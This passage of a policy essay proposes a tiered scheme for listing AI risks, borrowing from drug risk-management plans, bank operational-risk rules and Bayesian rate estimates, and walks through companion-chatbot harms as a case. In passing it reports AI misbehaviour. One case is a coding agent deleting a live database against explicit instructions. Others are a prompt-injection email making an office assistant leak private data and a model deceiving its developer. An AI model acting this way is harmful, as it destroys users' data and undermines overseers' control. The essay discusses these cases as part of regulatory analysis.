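Open questions can also disappear when a risk management plan ends. *Current situation and issues regarding termination of risk management plans in Japan* examined 69 drugs whose plans had ended. For 16 of them, the package insert omitted potential risks listed in the plan, and for 11 it omitted what the plan had listed as "missing information". A regulator that removes an entry should therefore keep a public record of the entry and the reason for its removal.

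### Why bank regulators gave up on a single figure

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Fraud and computer failures are typical examples. Under the former rules, which the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) sets out, a bank could calculate the capital it needed for such losses with its own model. The Basel Committee is an international body of bank regulators. It required every model to use four elements:

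- the bank's own past losses
- relevant losses at other banks
- experts' scenarios of severe losses
- indicators of the bank's business conditions and internal controls

This mixture was sensible. The bank could rely more on scenarios where severe losses were possible but it had seen few, and it had to check its scenarios against actual losses over time.

The Basel Committee let each bank choose its model and weights, subject to its supervisor's approval. Each bank had to estimate the total annual loss that it would exceed only once in 1,000 years, and could usually do so with as little as five years of its own data. Suppose a bank averages one loss above €1 million a year, and the average yearly number of losses above *x* million euros is *x*<sup>−α</sup>. The size of a once-in-1,000-years loss is then €1 billion if α is 1, but €100 million if α is 1.5. Five years of records would contain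 about five losses above €1 million, far too few to tell which value of α is right, so the bank's choice of model could change the estimate tenfold.

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed abolishing these models in its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016). It said they were unduly complex and had left some banks with too little capital. It also said that banks' results could not be properly compared, which had eroded confidence in the published capital ratios.

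The replacement is a standard formula based on a bank's financial statements and past losses. It took effect in the international rules in January 2023. The formula no longer uses scenarios, and countries can choose whether to count past losses, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*. Peters and two co-authors (2016) had called the proposed formula unstable and insensitive to risk. They wanted regulators to keep the internal models and standardise them.

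AI regulators could repeat both mistakes. If each developer decides how much weight to give its incidents, tests and scenarios, it can choose the weights that suit it, and outsiders will struggle to compare the results. Once people stop trusting these figures, regulators may instead use something easy to measure, such as the size of a bank or the computation used to train a model. Common rules for weighing the evidence would make the first mistake less likely, and separate lists would let outsiders see which evidence supports each decision.

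### Entry before harm

A scheme for AI could copy the three lists and attach heavier duties as the evidence improves. One version would look like this.

| Status | Evidence needed | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A plausible mechanism that nobody has studied properly | Developers study the question by a set date |
| Potential risk | A mechanism and at least one supporting study, test result or near miss | Regular tests, figures on use, and incident reports |
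| High risk | Two independent, well-documented serious incidents, or a crossed capability threshold if the harm would be irreversible | Safeguards before sale or release |

No government uses this combination. The closest existing rule for classifying AI as high-risk before it causes harm is probably the EU's Code of Practice, which names four systemic risks and requires signatories to look for others.

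People who distrust speculative rules could point to Japan, where none of the 119 suspected risks was removed from the lists as unfounded in eight years. An AI list that is easy to join and hard to leave would gradually accumulate outdated concerns. The first two levels partly address this objection because they require only process duties, which cost relatively little and produce the evidence needed to remove an entry. Each entry would also include, from the start, a description of what result would count against it.

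Irreversible harms are still hard to handle, because a test result alone would trigger expensive safeguards, some of which would prove unnecessary. These false alarms are acceptable because waiting for two recorded pandemics would defeat the scheme's purpose.

### Revising the lists and the tests

Officials would also use incidents to move entries up or down. Article 7 of the AI Act is the closest model for adding entries, since its criteria already combine recorded and expected harm. The European drug guideline is a better model for removing them.

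The main difficulty is that incident collections rarely show how common a harm is. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 disclosed events involving AI agents, systems that act through tools such as email or a programmer's files. Of these events, 184 (38%) caused actual harm. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 attacks and failures observed in real use, but in only 5 of the 285 cases where researchers had disclosed or demonstrated a weakness. If researchers published more demonstrations next year, the overall share would fall without agents becoming any safer. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates.

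A regulator could require developers to supply usage figures for every potential risk, and could publish them in broad ranges to protect trade secrets. It would still have to account for harms that nobody reports.

Incidents can improve capability tests even without figures on use. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of whether attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. Every test involves an attacker, but the registry contains 92 safety failures that involved none. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after people had repeatedly told it not to make changes. An agent that passed every InjecAgent test could still do this. A regulator could require developers to compare their tests with recent incidents once a year and explain any gaps they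 leave open.

### Near misses

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes how a hazard can develop into harm. A flaw in a system is a hazard. Using the system where the flaw matters creates a dangerous situation, which may lead to a near miss or to harm. Reports of near misses let officials learn about this sequence before anyone is harmed.

American aviation has the most developed reporting practice. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. The closest rule in AI law is the clause in California's SB 53 that covers a model deceiving its developer, but it applies to very few events.

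Near misses are useful partly because they are more common than disasters. Suppose developers report 20 in two years, and in comparable cases one in 50 leads to serious harm. The expected rate of serious harm is then

(20 / 2) × (1 / 50) = 0.2 a year

or one case every five years, although none has occurred yet. The one in 50 is an assumption, but experts can revise it as cases accumulate.

Developers already have trouble with the volume of alerts. Sidhu and colleagues note that people have to check what automated monitors flag, and that this work may become harder to manage as systems grow. A duty to report every blocked request would make the important cases hard to find. The duty could instead cover events in which only one remaining barrier, or luck, prevented serious harm. A developer would not have to report a routine refusal, but would have to report that an agent was about to delete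 a hospital's records if it was stopped only because an employee happened to be watching.

Researchers' demonstrations also need a separate label, because they prove that an attack is possible but don't measure how often criminals try it. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data. Kumar and colleagues recorded this as a demonstrated weakness because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

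### Harms that fit nowhere

The bank rules cover new kinds of loss because they define operational risk so broadly that almost any failure inside a bank falls under it. Banks sort their losses into seven types afterwards. By contrast, the Commission can add a use to the EU's high-risk list only if it already belongs to one of eight areas.

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the EU's AI Office to develop a method for assessing risks that includes adding new areas, as the European Commission notes in its review. But a new area would still need new legislation. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, considers self-help therapy chatbots the most revealing case, because people have died in Europe and these products still fall outside the high-risk rules.

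An open class would temporarily cover harms that fit no existing area. After receiving a few credible reports of such a harm, a regulator would have to open a file, collect evidence and decide within a year whether to propose a new category.

If a law banned or penalized "other harmful AI", companies could fairly complain that they cannot comply with an undefined category, and officials could use the law against products they disliked. The open class should therefore place most of the work on the regulator. Developers would only have to keep relevant records and answer questions, and the regulator would close the file after a year unless it published reasons for continuing. New restrictions on products would still require a defined category.

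### Dates and triggers

Drug plans have fixed reporting dates, but a company also revises its plan when it seeks approval for a significant new use, when new data change the list of concerns, or when a regulator asks. An AI scheme, too, needs both scheduled reviews and reviews triggered by events, so that somebody checks entries nobody has complained about and urgent evidence does not have to wait for the next date.

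For AI, useful triggers for a review would include a model crossing a capability threshold, a serious incident with a new mechanism, and a sudden rise in one product's share of a certain kind of report. The last of these could start from the drug regulators' rule of thumb of at least three cases and a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2. A trigger would not decide the review's result.

Small companies may struggle to follow rules that change every few months, and a regulator with limited staff may do reviews badly if it has to do many of them. For most uses, officials could collect proposed changes and put them into effect once a year. Only an irreversible or quickly spreading harm would justify an earlier change.

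### How much should one event count?

Officials also need a consistent way to decide how much one incident, or a year without any, should change their minds. Bayesian updating treats their starting belief, called the prior, as if it were a certain amount of evidence. Suppose the prior is worth one event in ten years. If *k* events then occur in *t* years, the new estimate of the yearly rate is

(1 + *k*) / (10 + *t*)

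After two years without an event, the estimated rate is 1/12, or about 0.083 events a year. If one event occurs in those two years, the estimate is 2/12, or about 0.167. Without a prior, the estimates would be zero and one half, so a single event would change officials' estimate from "never" to "every other year". The formula assumes that events occur independently at a steady rate and that uncertainty about this rate follows a gamma distribution, a standard choice for quantities that cannot be negative.

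A prior has both a rate and a weight, which is how much evidence it counts as. A prior of ten events in 100 years has the same rate as a prior of one event in 10 years, but ten times the weight.

| Prior | Starting estimate, events a year | After two years with no event | After two years with one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 event in 10 years | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 10 events in 100 years | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.108 |
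| 1 event in 1,000 years | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Suppose safeguards cost €10 million a year and would prevent a harm that costs €100 million each time it occurs. They are worth having if the harm would otherwise occur more than 0.1 times a year. After one event, officials with either of the first two priors would require the safeguards, but officials with the third would not. Those officials would need to see 100 events in two years before their estimate rose above 0.1 a year, even though the observed rate would then be 50 a year. A prior that conflicts so badly with events is wrong, and officials should replace it long before then.

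Whoever sets the prior can therefore decide the outcome before there is any evidence. A developer has a reason to choose a low rate and weight it heavily, while a campaign group has a reason to choose a high rate. The bank rules are an example of why each company should not choose its own. The regulator should set the prior after hearing from both sides and publish it before the incidents come in, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them.

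The regulator should also publish what an optimistic and a pessimistic prior would each imply. If both lead to the same decision, the disagreement does not matter. Otherwise, the regulator has to choose openly and explain which mistake it would rather risk. For harms as serious as a pandemic, elected legislators should probably make that choice.

The rate changes as new models arrive, which complicates the calculation. Officials could count a year with weaker models as, say, half a year of evidence. If the first of the two quiet years counted as half, the estimate would be 1/11.5, or 0.087, slightly higher than if both years counted in full.

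The limit for removing a category needs to be lower than the limit for adding one. If both were 0.1, a category with the first prior would be removed after its first year without an incident and added back after the next incident. With a removal limit of 0.05, removing the category on the incident record alone would take more than ten years without an incident. That is very slow for AI, so officials would need other evidence, such as a trial in which people with a model's help do no better than people without it.

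### Reviews are slower than the spread of models

The EU's first yearly review appeared in May 2026 but only covered incidents up to about a year earlier, so it left out a harm first recorded in June 2025. If the next review follows the same schedule, it will cover that harm in May 2027, almost two years after it was first recorded. Adding a use to the list of high-risk uses would take even longer.

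AI abilities spread much faster. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. In October 2026, it estimated a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

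| Delay | Length |
|---|---|
| Newest incident in the EU review to publication | About 12 months |
| Harm first recorded just after the cut-off to the next review | Almost 24 months |
| Best closed model to a comparable downloadable one, overall | About 3 months |
| The same gap in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The review took 12 months to publish, which could be four times as long as downloadable models needed to match what the best closed models could do at the start. These gaps are based on benchmark scores, so they don't show how soon criminals will use an ability or how much damage they will do. Some attacks can also come much sooner. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that a downloadable model, GLM 5.3, turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

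A slow review is worse for some harms than for others. An unfair hiring program keeps rejecting applicants while officials deliberate, but officials can still order its maker to change it. They cannot recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded its weights. For harms of that kind, a yearly review of incidents can correct the rules but is too slow to be the first protection.

A capability threshold on closed models can give some warning of what downloadable models will be able to do. When OpenAI classed Astra as Critical for cyberattacks on 1 September 2026, downloadable models were six to seven months behind closed ones, so they might have similar abilities by March or April 2027. Governments could use those months to fix important software and decide what to require of developers who publish weights. Crossing the threshold should therefore start a review immediately, with a deadline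 of perhaps two months. This works only if the first developer to reach the threshold keeps its weights private and tells the authorities promptly.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots, step by step

The table shows how this scheme would have treated companion chatbots if it had existed since 2021, based only on evidence that was public at the time.

| Date | New evidence | Status under the scheme |
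|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | DeepMind researchers describe how treating a chatbot as human could lead to unsafe reliance | Missing information |
| December 2022 | A study finds emotional dependence among Replika users | Potential risk |
| March 2023 | A Belgian newspaper reports a death after weeks of conversations | Potential risk, with an immediate review |
| October 2024 | The lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death describes a second case with a similar pattern | High risk, after a review |

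Chatbots would have counted as a potential risk from December 2022, before the first widely reported death, based on a mechanism of harm and one study of users. This would not have required a capability test, because the danger lies in how people use the product. Developers would have had to count users, ask how many were children, and report conversations with signs of self-harm. OpenAI published its estimate of such conversations in October 2025. An earlier reporting duty could have produced similar figures from companion apps two years sooner.

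The high-risk listing of companion chatbots would have come later, in April 2025 if the review after October 2024 had taken six months. That is only a month before New York enacted its law, but at least 20 months ahead of the EU, which still has not listed them. The scheme's main benefit would therefore have been two years of better information, and perhaps some early safeguards by companies concerned by what they found.

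The date also depends on requiring two serious cases. If the minimum were three, as in the drug regulators' rule of thumb, officials would have waited for the August 2025 lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, and New York would have acted first. If one case were enough, the listing would have come in 2023, based on a newspaper report that nobody had investigated thoroughly.

Even several deaths among chatbot users would not prove that chatbots had caused them. The E2E guideline advises drug companies to find out how often a harm occurs among similar patients who do not take the drug. Suppose ten in every 100,000 people in a group die by suicide each year, and five million of them use a chatbot. About 500 users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A few lawsuits cannot show whether the true number is higher or lower, or how many lives a crisis procedure would save.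 But they can show what a chatbot said to someone in danger, which is enough to justify requiring such a procedure.

Designing a scheme to identify a harm is easy once everyone knows about it. The DeepMind paper described 21 risks, and treating each as a high-risk category would have covered emotional dependence along with many harms that may never become serious. Requiring a second piece of evidence, which the study of Replika users provided for emotional dependence, would have excluded some of the other risks. Finding out how many would require applying the same rules to all 21.

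Companion chatbots could also move back down the list. The regulator could require large developers to give independent researchers enough data to compare heavy users with similar people who use chatbots little or not at all. If several good studies found no more self-harm among heavy users, including teenagers, officials should relax the high-risk duties. They should keep collecting usage figures and incident reports, because the next generation of chatbots might affect people differently.
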